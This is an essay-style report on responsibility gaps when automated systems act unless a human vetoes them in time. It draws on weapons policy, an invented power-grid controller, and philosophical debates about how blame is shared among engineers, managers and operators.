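# Responsibility gaps and the spread of blame when machines act unless stopped

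## Systems that act unless stopped, and what responsibility requires

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no one is an appropriate target for it. Philosophers and lawyers mostly discuss such gaps in relation to machines that choose their own actions, such as weapons, cars and the software that runs power grids. A common way to keep a person in charge of such a machine is to give a supervisor the power to stop it. The machine announces what it is about to do and goes ahead without permission unless the supervisor stops it within a set time. If the action kills somebody, the engineers can say they did not foresee it, and the supervisor can say he never ordered it. The machine seems the wrong kind of thing to blame. How good those replies are depends on how the arrangement works and on what responsibility requires in general.

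### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners describe a decision as a loop and classify systems by the person's role in it. Under human-in-the-loop control, the system cannot act until a person approves. Under human-on-the-loop control, it may act without approval, while a person watches and can stop it. Under human-out-of-the-loop control, no one can intervene once the system is running. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that this vocabulary has reached White House nuclear policy, which forbids agencies from using AI meant to remove a human "in the loop" from a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

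Finer scales existed before the slogan. In a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation. Most people now know the list from a 2000 summary, reprinted in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers first a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what the person learns afterwards.

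Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reduced the scale to five levels for weapons in his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. A person either deliberates about a target before any attack (level 1), chooses from the program's list (2), approves the program's choice (3), has a restricted time to veto that choice (4), or plays no part (5). Sharkey rejects level 4, mainly because a short window leaves the person no time to doubt the program's choice. The scales correspond roughly as follows.

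| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Sharkey | US military category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | levels 1–5 | levels 1–3 | semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | level 6 | level 4 | operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | levels 7–10 | level 5 | other autonomous weapons |

The last column follows the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), whose categories match the levels only loosely. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. Shneiderman objects more fundamentally that a single line from human control to automation makes designers think they must trade one for the other. A modern camera, for example, is highly automated, yet its user still feels in control of it. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.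 The levels are useful here only for marking the step from level 5 to level 6.

### Where such systems exist

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Once switched on, the weapon can select and attack targets with no further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of autonomous weapons, though it still defines an operator as a person. The definition of operator-supervised weapons requires that operators be able to stop the weapon but doesn't require an announcement or a countdown, so the notice-and-veto systems in this report are a stricter kind of on-the-loop control than the Pentagon requires.

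Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this requirement for operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or craft with people aboard, by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment, not people. The exception is reasonable because a ship's crew cannot deliberate over each incoming missile, but it means that the lighter procedure applies to weapons whose operators have the least time to object. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the policy, as Just Security reported in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

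The same machine can run under more than one arrangement. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", able to fly the whole mission while a person supervises. But Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, notes that in practice the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The drone is therefore used with a human in the loop, although it could operate without one. So someone chooses the default, and it may not be the engineers.

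An ordinary, harmless civilian example of on-the-loop control is a computer that will restart in ten minutes unless its user postpones the update. Kia's *Advance warning*, a page of its owner's manual, describes a more serious one: before the car's emergency stop function acts, the driver gets a warning message, a sound and a vibrating steering wheel, and a response from the driver ends the alerts. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators as devices that leave no time to intervene, so careful design and testing have to replace intervention. RAPS, in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that a surgeon overseeing an eye-surgery robot may know too little about its state when intervening, so oversight works better as continuous monitoring and periodic review.

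### One cycle, in an invented control room

This report uses one invented example throughout. An automated controller manages the load on a regional power grid. When it calculates that it must reduce demand, it sends the duty operator a notice that it will cut power to a district in 60 seconds unless the operator stops it. It sends 40 of these notices a shift, and 1 in 200 is mistaken. One evening it sends a mistaken notice and the operator does not press stop. The district loses power, and a patient there who depends on home oxygen dies.

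Each cycle has five steps.

1. **Detection.** The controller reads its sensors, infers that a line is about to overload, and picks a district. An error can enter here through a faulty sensor, or through a pattern that the controller learned wrongly.
2. **Notice.** A message appears with the district, the reason and the time. A mistaken notice may look exactly like a sound one, because the controller builds both from its own reading of the grid.
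3. **Veto window.** The 60 seconds start when the controller sends the notice, whether or not anyone has read it. Out of that minute the operator must find time to see the message, understand it, check it against something independent, decide, and press the button.
4. **Action.** The breakers open. The operator can restore the power afterwards, but that does not help the patient.
5. **Record.** The log shows when the notice went out, that no stop came, and when the cut took place. It contains nothing about what the operator saw or thought.

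At forty notices a shift, with 1 in 200 mistaken, there is one mistaken notice every five shifts on average. An operator who never touched the button would do the right thing 199 times out of 200, and would make no mistakes on about 82 percent of shifts.

### From "wait for yes" to "go unless no"

Suppose the utility had bought a version of the same controller that waited for approval. If the operator reads a notice and agrees with it, both versions cut the power. They differ when the operator is on the phone or asleep, feels vaguely uneasy about the notice and can't resolve that within a minute, or presses a button whose cable has come loose. In all of these cases, the controller that acts unless stopped cuts the power, while the one that waits for approval does nothing.

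An unsure operator who does nothing blocks the cut if the system waits for approval, but allows it if the system acts unless stopped. The two designs also leave different evidence. An approval has a time stamp, and an investigator can ask what the operator meant by it. A lack of response could mean that the operator agreed, hesitated or was away, or that a cable was broken, and the log looks the same in each case.

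Still, a controller that waits for approval is not safer in general. If the overload is real and the operator is on the phone, waiting may let one failing line black out a whole region, with many more patients in it. Acting unless stopped makes sense where delay usually does more harm than a mistaken action. The utility's managers may well have been right to choose that default, for 199 notices out of 200. But they decided in advance which mistakes would go through when nobody was paying attention. That was a human choice, and someone can answer for it.

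### What it takes to be responsible

Many people helped cause the patient's death, including the engineers, the manager who chose the default and the operator, and so did the controller. But someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the case of a careful scientist who is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but she is morally responsible for them only in a version of the story where she drops the tube on purpose. The chapter also distinguishes role responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. A duty operator has such duties, and neglecting one can itself deserve blame.

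In this report, moral responsibility means being related to an act, omission or outcome in a way that can make praise or blame for it fitting. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify what happened to someone entitled to ask. Liability is a legal duty to pay, or exposure to legal punishment, with or without moral fault. These three can fall on different people after the same event. The operator may owe the regulator an explanation of that minute, give a good one and turn out to be blameless. The utility may have to compensate the family even if nobody who works there did anything wrong. A manager who knew the notices were coming too fast to check might deserve blame even though no court would hold them liable.

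Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The control condition requires that the person could influence the outcome in the relevant way. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

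The engineers did not touch the controller that evening, and the operator held it for a minute, so their responsibility may depend on whether control must last until the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it need not, using the case of a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He controls nothing at the moment of the crash, but he chose the risk. The argument is persuasive, but it works only because the driver knew about the seizures, so responsibility in such cases depends largely on the knowledge condition.

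That condition has several parts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John must arguably have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, its likely consequences and some alternative. Some philosophers say he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, others only that somebody might get hurt. Under the stricter view, almost nobody in the grid case would be blameworthy, since nobody had that patient in mind. The looser view requires only awareness that a blackout can hurt people, which every operator has. Philosophers also disagree about whether the thought must be present at the time. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy, and the same could hold for an operator who learned about home medical equipment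 in training but did not think of it that evening.

An excuse blocks blame for an act that was wrong. The usual ones answer to the two conditions:

- Ignorance: "I thought the button was a light switch."
- Compulsion: somebody held a gun to the person's head, or locked him up.
- Accident: the fly in the scientist's eye.

On the common view, ignorance excuses someone only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. If John threw away the safety booklet unread, and is to blame for that, he is also to blame for the broken arm. Likewise, the engineers' plea that they could not have known depends on whether they tried to find out, for instance by asking the utility which homes relied on electrical medical equipment. A justification differs from an excuse because it denies that the act was wrong. John would have needed no excuse if he had started the treadmill to throw Mary clear of a bullet.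 A correct cut that saves the region might be justified even if a patient dies, but the mistaken cut saved nothing, so whoever answers for it needs an excuse.

Some agents are not appropriate targets of blame because they lack the capacities it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives very young children and animals as the standard examples. Most people would put the grid controller in the same group.

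### Three ways to end up without a culprit

When an inquiry ends without naming anyone, people tend to conclude that nobody is responsible, but that conclusion can cover three different situations. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the investigators had a perfect record of what everyone did, knew and could have found out.

In a responsibility gap, even a perfect record of events would show no one at fault. Suppose the controller had learned from its data a rule that failed in one rare combination of weather and demand, that no reasonable test would have exposed it, and that the operator checked every instrument and found nothing wrong. The family would have lost someone to a mistake and have no one they could fairly blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines produce cases like this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that they need not,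 because whoever deploys such a machine usually knows what kinds of accident it can cause, but it accepts that a gap can exist when the consequences were unforeseeable.

Diffusion of responsibility looks like a responsibility gap from outside, but a perfect record would show many small faults. A tester signed off on too few trials, a manager let the notices climb to 40 a shift, and the operator only glanced at this one. The chapter's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The chapter holds that several people were to blame and that the difficulty is knowing how much each should answer for. That seems only half right, because even an investigator who knew everything might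 find that each person's share was slight and that none came close to matching the deaths.

Sometimes, though, one person is plainly at fault and nobody can find out who. The chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum: somebody was wrong to drop it, but that person is long gone. In the control room, it might be a technician who switched off a sensor alarm for convenience, using a login the whole team shared. A perfect record would identify the technician, but so would separate logins, which are a much simpler measure. Separate logins would not help a family whose loss fell into a true gap.

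## Engineers: the argument that no one can answer for a learning system

The engineers finished the grid controller long before the patient died, and their defence is that nobody could have known what it would do that evening. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), built a general argument out of this kind of defence. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
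2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So they do not control what it does in that situation.
5. So they are not responsible for it.

Matthias concludes that morality and the law have to find a way to deal with the gap. He does not propose that society give up learning machines, because he thinks traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for anything simpler.

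### What learning changes

With ordinary machines, the manual determines who controls what. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer, because candles don't normally explode. The manual, or common knowledge in the case of a candle, tells owners what to expect and so transfers control to them. A learning machine can change after its makers have written the manual, so it may do something the manual never mentioned even though no part of it is broken.

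One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that technicians steer from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame and the public bears the cost. He then imagines a rover that steers itself, storing a video image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and avoiding ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this rover falls into a hole, the operator can say that no one on Earth sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound, and that the rover collected the misleading images on Mars.

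How much control the engineers lose depends on the method. In a conventional program, they write every instruction and can find and correct every error. An expert system draws conclusions from written rules, and although its programmers may not know in what order it will apply them, they can still read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to check it by running test cases. Reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error, often continues after the system goes into service. The system then makes mistakes in service as part of learning, and earlier tests may no longer describe how it behaves. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program.

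It is hard to predict what a learning system will do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car's vision system that rates an object as 83 percent likely to be a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, the system might rate the object as 26 percent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 percent likely to be a road sign. The paper adds that nobody can write a complete specification for driving in a city, because the streets are too varied and keep changing. Still, many neural networks today keep fixed weights once they are in service, so Matthias's point about machines that go on learning does not apply to them.

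The argument's weak point is its link between control and prediction. Engineers who cannot say what a machine will do next may know quite well how often it goes wrong and what happens when it does. Matthias dismisses this knowledge because, he says, even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend cannot predict a crash, but is to blame if there is one. If "predict" means foreseeing the particular event, then control doesn't require prediction. If it means knowing roughly what could go wrong and how often, then the makers of most learning machines can do it, or could if they tried. Matthias needs the word to mean the same thing in both premises, and it's hard to find a meaning that makes both true.

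### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines a pilotless aircraft, run by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In this case, nothing malfunctioned, and the machine had full information and reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The attack would be a war crime if a person had carried it out. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because people deserve to know who killed their relatives and why.

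He considers the programmers first. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns may act on its experience more than on its original programming. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for the shells that miss. Sparrow accepts that the same goes for existing autonomous weapons, which are only somewhat unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he argues, the officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it, so blaming the officer for the result becomes unfair. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish a machine in a way that mattered.

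Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that come between the commander and the killing and that no commander fully controls, but the child does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. This is a bigger problem than unpredictability, because a child sent to kill someone may be more likely to reach the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in the same position for the foreseeable future, so using them would wrong either the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or the officer who takes the blame.

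The comparison helps Sparrow less than it seems to, because most people would hold a commander who armed children responsible for the killings as well as for recruiting them. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending the children but not of each killing. That distinction is real, but it will not matter much to the victims' relatives, who could blame the commander either way. Sparrow's argument also depends on machines that choose in a strong sense. The grid controller only compares sensor readings with what it has learned about overloads, so it is closer to the artillery.

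### Carelessness and control

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer replied that someone can always be held to account, namely those who risked the harm or made some small causal contribution to it. Oimann (2023) summarises their view this way in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons. Königs (2022) makes a more cautious version of the point in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to find out what might go wrong. It injures bystanders. She could not control or predict what it did, but she is plainly to blame because she should have tried to reduce the risk. She would be even more clearly to blame had she known the risk was high.

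Königs then gives believers in the gap a choice. They can say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is absurd, or they can say which people it does excuse. He doesn't deny that gaps could exist, but he thinks nobody has properly described when they occur.

The reply is strongest against people who put a machine into service knowing that nobody can predict it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) say that a well-informed commander can be culpable for choosing to send such a system on a mission in which it kills civilians, and so can a car company manager who puts one on the road. In these cases, the commander or manager should have worried about the unpredictability that Matthias treats as an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about developers, who often have little say in whether a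 product ships.

Oimann objects that this misses the kind of responsibility believers in the gap mean, which is responsibility after the fact for what the weapon did in use. A manufacturer's duty to build a safe rifle never cancelled the soldier's responsibility for firing it. So when a machine replaces the soldier, finding its designers at fault does not supply the responsibility the soldier would have had. The objection has some force in war, where the law assigns separate duties to those who make weapons and those who use them. It has less force in the grid case, because if carelessness in the design office caused the blackout, the family has someone to blame for the death.

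In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders lack control. On his view, someone can control an outcome if it depends reliably enough on which order they give, even if they do not carry out the order themselves or foresee the details. A commander who could have prevented the bombing by keeping the aircraft on the ground may have control in this sense. So may the utility manager who chose to let the controller act unless stopped, but to be responsible, the manager would also have to meet the knowledge condition.

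Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that the technology does not create a gap at all. He therefore disagrees both with those who want to halt AI because of the gap and with those who want to bridge it. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. The notes to an interview with him, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, list several sides of responsibility: attributing an act to someone, holding someone to account for it, and asking someone for their reasons. These distinctions are useful, but they don't help a family that wants to know whom to blame.

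Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible, so blame cannot be both fitting and impossible. The argument works against anyone who defines a gap as a case where blame really is fitting. It does not work against this report's weaker definition, on which blame only seems called for, because the family can be mistaken that blame is called for and still have nobody to blame.

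They think people see gaps for two reasons. Some assume that every terrible event must be somebody's fault. Others look only at the people closest to the event and overlook "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may be indirectly to blame. For example, a self-driving car's engineers may have been negligent even if nobody was at the wheel.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing the responsibility gap with the "control gap". A machine has a control gap when its control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he starts the car, whether or not he hits anyone. The concept therefore applies before an accident, when someone can still act to prevent it. In a later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes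 replacing the responsibility gap with two concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

### When everyone took care

Defenders of the gap can accept nearly all of this and point to the cases it leaves unresolved. Oimann separates easy cases, in which someone used a weapon as a tool for a crime, from hard ones, in which the weapon caused harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The replies about negligence do not help with the hard cases.

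One response is to call such harms accidents. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Oimann sets out, compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, and engineers have to meet that standard. If the bridge collapses in a storm so rare that nobody was obliged to plan for it, people may die without anyone being responsible. Köhler makes a similar comparison with police dogs and racehorses, where someone can be hurt even when the handlers take every precaution.

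Whether an accident of this kind is a responsibility gap depends partly on definitions. Königs counts it as one if the system's autonomy means that nobody is responsible, but argues that such gaps are not much to worry about. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, link the dispute to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to feelings such as resentment. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues instead that people can have a strict duty to answer for harm even if they were not at fault, so AI leads to an abundance of responsibility.

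The bridge comparison has a more practical weakness. Engineers have had a long time to work out what counts as a sound bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for AI, so Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they need to show. They also worry about leaving the standard to experts. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors, because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. Burton and colleagues say that the first deaths involving self-driving vehicles showed the need for agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Until there is such agreement, the claim that everyone took due care is open to dispute.

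Even with a settled standard, a machine could expose people to an unacceptable risk although nobody had failed. Engineers could estimate the risk by the best available methods, conclude that it was tiny, and be wrong for reasons that nobody could have discovered. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's claim that a control gap in a machine will be due to some failure by its enablers therefore seems too strong. Matthias's argument is right about such cases, but they are far fewer than he thought, and they can arise with a new drug as easily as with a learning machine.

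### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the argument's focus on blame is too narrow. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, some of which can occur without a learning system.

- **Culpability.** Someone acts wrongly but has a legitimate excuse, as in an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why a program produced a diagnosis.
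- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In some US states, private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain errors in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design, run or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

The replies mostly deal with culpability. The table shows how far each one gets.

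| Reply | Culpability | Moral and public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless people are to blame (Köhler, Roughley and Sauer; Königs) | Closed if carelessness caused the harm | Open | Partly closed, since the prospect of blame encourages care |
| Commanders keep control (Himmelreich) | Closed if the commander also knew enough | Open | Open |
| Responsibility is flexible (Tigard) | Open if nobody was at fault | Partly closed, since people can still ask for reasons | Open |
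| The problem is missing control (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) | Closed if an enabler failed | Open | Partly closed: it states the duty but makes nobody willing or able to fulfil it |
| Some harms are accidents (Simpson and Müller) | Accepted as harmless | Open | Open |

The accountability gaps are the hardest to close by argument because they depend on what people can explain. If engineers cannot say why a neural network picked one district over another, establishing whether they were careless will not explain the choice. Software that makes the network's reasoning easier to inspect might help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that an explanation may come only after the harm, and only to a few specialists.

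### The grid engineers, with and without the missing test

Suppose the test plan for the grid controller included a cold evening with one sensor stuck at a high reading. The engineers skipped this test to meet a delivery date. It would have shown the controller sending mistaken notices, and the same fault caused the fatal notice. The engineers could have run the test, and they knew it was meant to catch such errors. They are culpable whether or not they knew which district would lose power or who lived there, and even though the controller had learned its rule from data.

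If the fault had nothing to do with the sensor, however, the patient would have died anyway. Skipping the test would still be a breach of duty, and the engineers would deserve blame for that but not for the death. If a manager shipped the controller over the engineers' objections, most of the blame belongs to the manager.

Now suppose that the engineers ran every reasonable test. For a system like this, reasonable testing goes beyond running many trials. Burton and colleagues describe the "safety case" that a car industry standard requires, which is a justification, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose and setting. They also describe how carmakers reduce risk by limiting where and when a system operates, for example to certain stretches of highway in certain weather. The grid engineers could similarly bar the controller from cutting power to districts where people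 depend on electrical medical equipment. Suppose they considered this too, and had good reason to think the utility had given every such patient a backup supply. The fatal notice came from a rare combination of weather and demand that no reasonable test would have included.

The engineers are not to blame for failing to find that fault. But they may still have something to answer for, because 1 in 200 of the controller's notices is mistaken. At 40 notices a shift and three shifts a day, that makes about 219 mistaken notices a year. If the tests showed a similar rate, the engineers could have foreseen that there would be mistaken cuts, even if they could not have foreseen this one, and they had a duty to tell the utility. If they did, and the managers accepted the risk to avoid more frequent regional blackouts, the managers have to justify that decision. There is a true responsibility gap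 only if that decision was also reasonable, or if the real error rate was much higher than anyone could have found out beforehand.

Even then, the engineers would owe the regulator and the family an account of what happened. If the controller is a neural network, they might be unable to give a full one.

### Whether a veto excuses the engineers

Engineers can also argue that they gave the operator a stop button. Matthias says that the operator of an ordinary machine takes over control of it, and responsibility for it, on receiving the manual. But he doubts that this works when the machine has more information than its supervisor, or acts too fast or on too many variables for anyone to follow. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. A specialist could check its results, but the program is only needed where no specialist is available.

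Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until faster combat and unreliable radio links pushed armies to drop the requirement. He also thinks it can be unclear how far the person who approves an attack is to blame. For example, a fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire based on icons that a computer has wrongly labelled friend or foe.

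The grid operator is in a similar position but has less time and does not need to approve anything. If the engineers provided no independent gauge, the operator has nothing to check the notice against. The engineers then cannot use the button as an excuse, and it may even count against them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that when bad design or management leaves the people running an organisation unable to do their jobs, those people have an excuse, and the people behind the bad design or management are likely to be at fault.

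A well-designed veto can help justify the system's design by making the remaining risk small enough to accept. It still isn't an excuse in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't show that the engineers were ignorant of the risk or forced to take it. Whether the remaining risk is small enough depends on how many mistakes operators actually catch. If they caught nine in ten, about 22 mistaken cuts a year would still go through, and the engineers and the utility would have to defend that number themselves, not leave operators on duty to answer for it. The operator's share of responsibility doesn't automatically reduce theirs, since, as Oimann notes, there is no fixed amount to divide among the people involved.

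If the engineers had installed an independent gauge, measured how often operators caught mistakes in realistic conditions, and given the utility the results, they would have a good defence. An operator who had a working gauge and enough time to read it but still did not press stop would be harder to excuse.

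## Operators: when failing to press stop makes a person responsible

The controller opened the breakers and cut the power after the grid operator let 60 seconds pass without pressing stop. Failing to act, which philosophers call an omission, often seems less wrong than acting. Few people would call someone a killer for not giving to famine relief, but people judge parents who let their baby starve much more harshly. So it matters what kind of omission the operator's was, and whether the operator could have done anything useful in that minute.

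### Doing harm and allowing it

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard illustrates the usual distinction between doing and allowing harm with Bob, who has a snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear the road only by pushing the boulder down a slope onto Victor, who cannot get out of the way. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may not push the boulder, but he may drive past one that is already rolling. Victor dies and Bob survives whether Bob pushes the boulder or drives past, so the difference seems to be that pushing it does harm and driving past only allows it.

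This distinction helps the operator less than one might expect, because it concerns how good a reason someone needs for doing or allowing harm. Bob has an excellent reason for driving past, whereas pressing a button takes the operator almost no effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Warren Quinn held that letting someone die without justification can be as bad as killing without justification. An operator who saw that the notice was mistaken, but let the minute run out from laziness, could not use the fact that they had only allowed the death as an excuse.

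It is also unclear whether operators only allow harm. Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it. By this test, an operator who fails to stop a sequence that began elsewhere allows harm. But Foot accepted that doing nothing can sometimes count as doing harm, as when an actor spoils a performance by not turning up.

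Quinn's best-known example is closer to an operator's situation. A passenger on a train, on the way to rescue five people, sees a person on the track ahead. Pulling the cord would stop the train but make the rescue too late, so the passenger doesn't pull it. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person on the track, even without acting, because the passenger controls the train and wants it to continue. A passenger who had some other reason for not pulling the cord, and would not have minded if someone else had pulled it, would merely have allowed the death.

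On this view, two operators who both leave the button alone can be doing different things. One reads the notice, agrees with it and wants the cut to go ahead, and so cuts the power through the controller. The other is on the phone and only allows the cut. This is odd because the operator who did the job but made an honest mistake counts as doing harm, while the one who neglected the job does not. The second operator is surely more to blame, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm cannot determine blame by itself.

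Woollard doubts that wanting the outcome is what matters. Suppose a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve. The driver doesn't want to hit anyone, but people would still say that the driver did the harm, because they treat a car as an extension of its driver's body. That habit developed with ordinary cars, and Woollard argues that people may need new conventions to decide who, if anyone, does what a driverless car does. A convention that treated the grid controller as an extension of the operator would be hard to defend, because the operator does not steer it and learns of each choice only after the controller has made it.

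### What makes an operator more than a bystander

A visitor touring the control room might read the fatal notice over the operator's shoulder and also be able to reach the button. The visitor's failure to press it would be a bystander's failure to help. Most people would judge the operator more severely, mainly because of the operator's job. Benchimol's *The Significance of Unintentional Omission* gives the example of a lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep on duty and fails to help a struggling swimmer. Other people asleep on the beach also fail to help, but watching the water was not their job.

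The law imposes duties to act in similar situations. The lawyer Stuart Babcock lists several grounds for these duties, including voluntarily taking on someone's care and creating the danger.

Still, the operator's duty is only to review the notices with the time and instruments that the utility provides, not to prevent every mistaken cut. If the time or instruments are inadequate, a patient may die even though the operator did the job properly.

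It also matters who switched the controller on. If operators do this at the start of each shift, then not pressing the button is less like failing to help a stranger and more like failing to call off one's own dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it in the afternoon. If the poisoner must choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that the poisoner must warn him, although normally one should save the five. Yet even if five people were about to drink the tea, the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to reach them in time. Hanna, the philosopher who devised this argument, concludes that letting one's own earlier act do harm is worse than merely allowing harm, but not as bad as doing it.

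Nobody has explained this middle position very well. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that Hanna thinks explanations of why it differs from allowing harm tend to imply that it is the same as doing harm, and vice versa. Unlike the poisoner, the operator did nothing wrong by switching on an approved controller. But the poisoner's case suggests that whoever switched the controller on has a stronger reason than the visitor to monitor it. If the controller runs day and night, that reason applies to the managers who put it into service, and an operator coming on shift has only the duties of the job.

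### When silence counts as consent

A utility might tell its operators that an unanswered notice counts as approved. People can agree by keeping quiet, as committee members do when the chair says that the minutes will stand unless someone objects. Their silence counts as agreement because they heard the chair, knew what silence would mean, had time to speak and could have objected without getting into trouble. An operator who is away from the desk has not seen the notice. One who has to justify every stop to an annoyed manager, but never has to justify a cut, is not as free to object as the committee members are.

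If an operator's silence meets these conditions, the operator cannot complain later that the utility acted without approval, and owes the utility an explanation for agreeing. If it doesn't, a line in the manual may still make the operator answerable under company rules, even though the operator never made a judgement. This is risky for operators because the log would list 40 approvals a shift, and after an accident the utility could present each of them as a considered decision.

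Even an operator who really consents to a cut can do so only on behalf of the utility, not the patient, who never had a say. The managers also remain responsible despite the operator's agreement, just as the engineers remain responsible despite the stop button.

### Sharks, and a window too short to use

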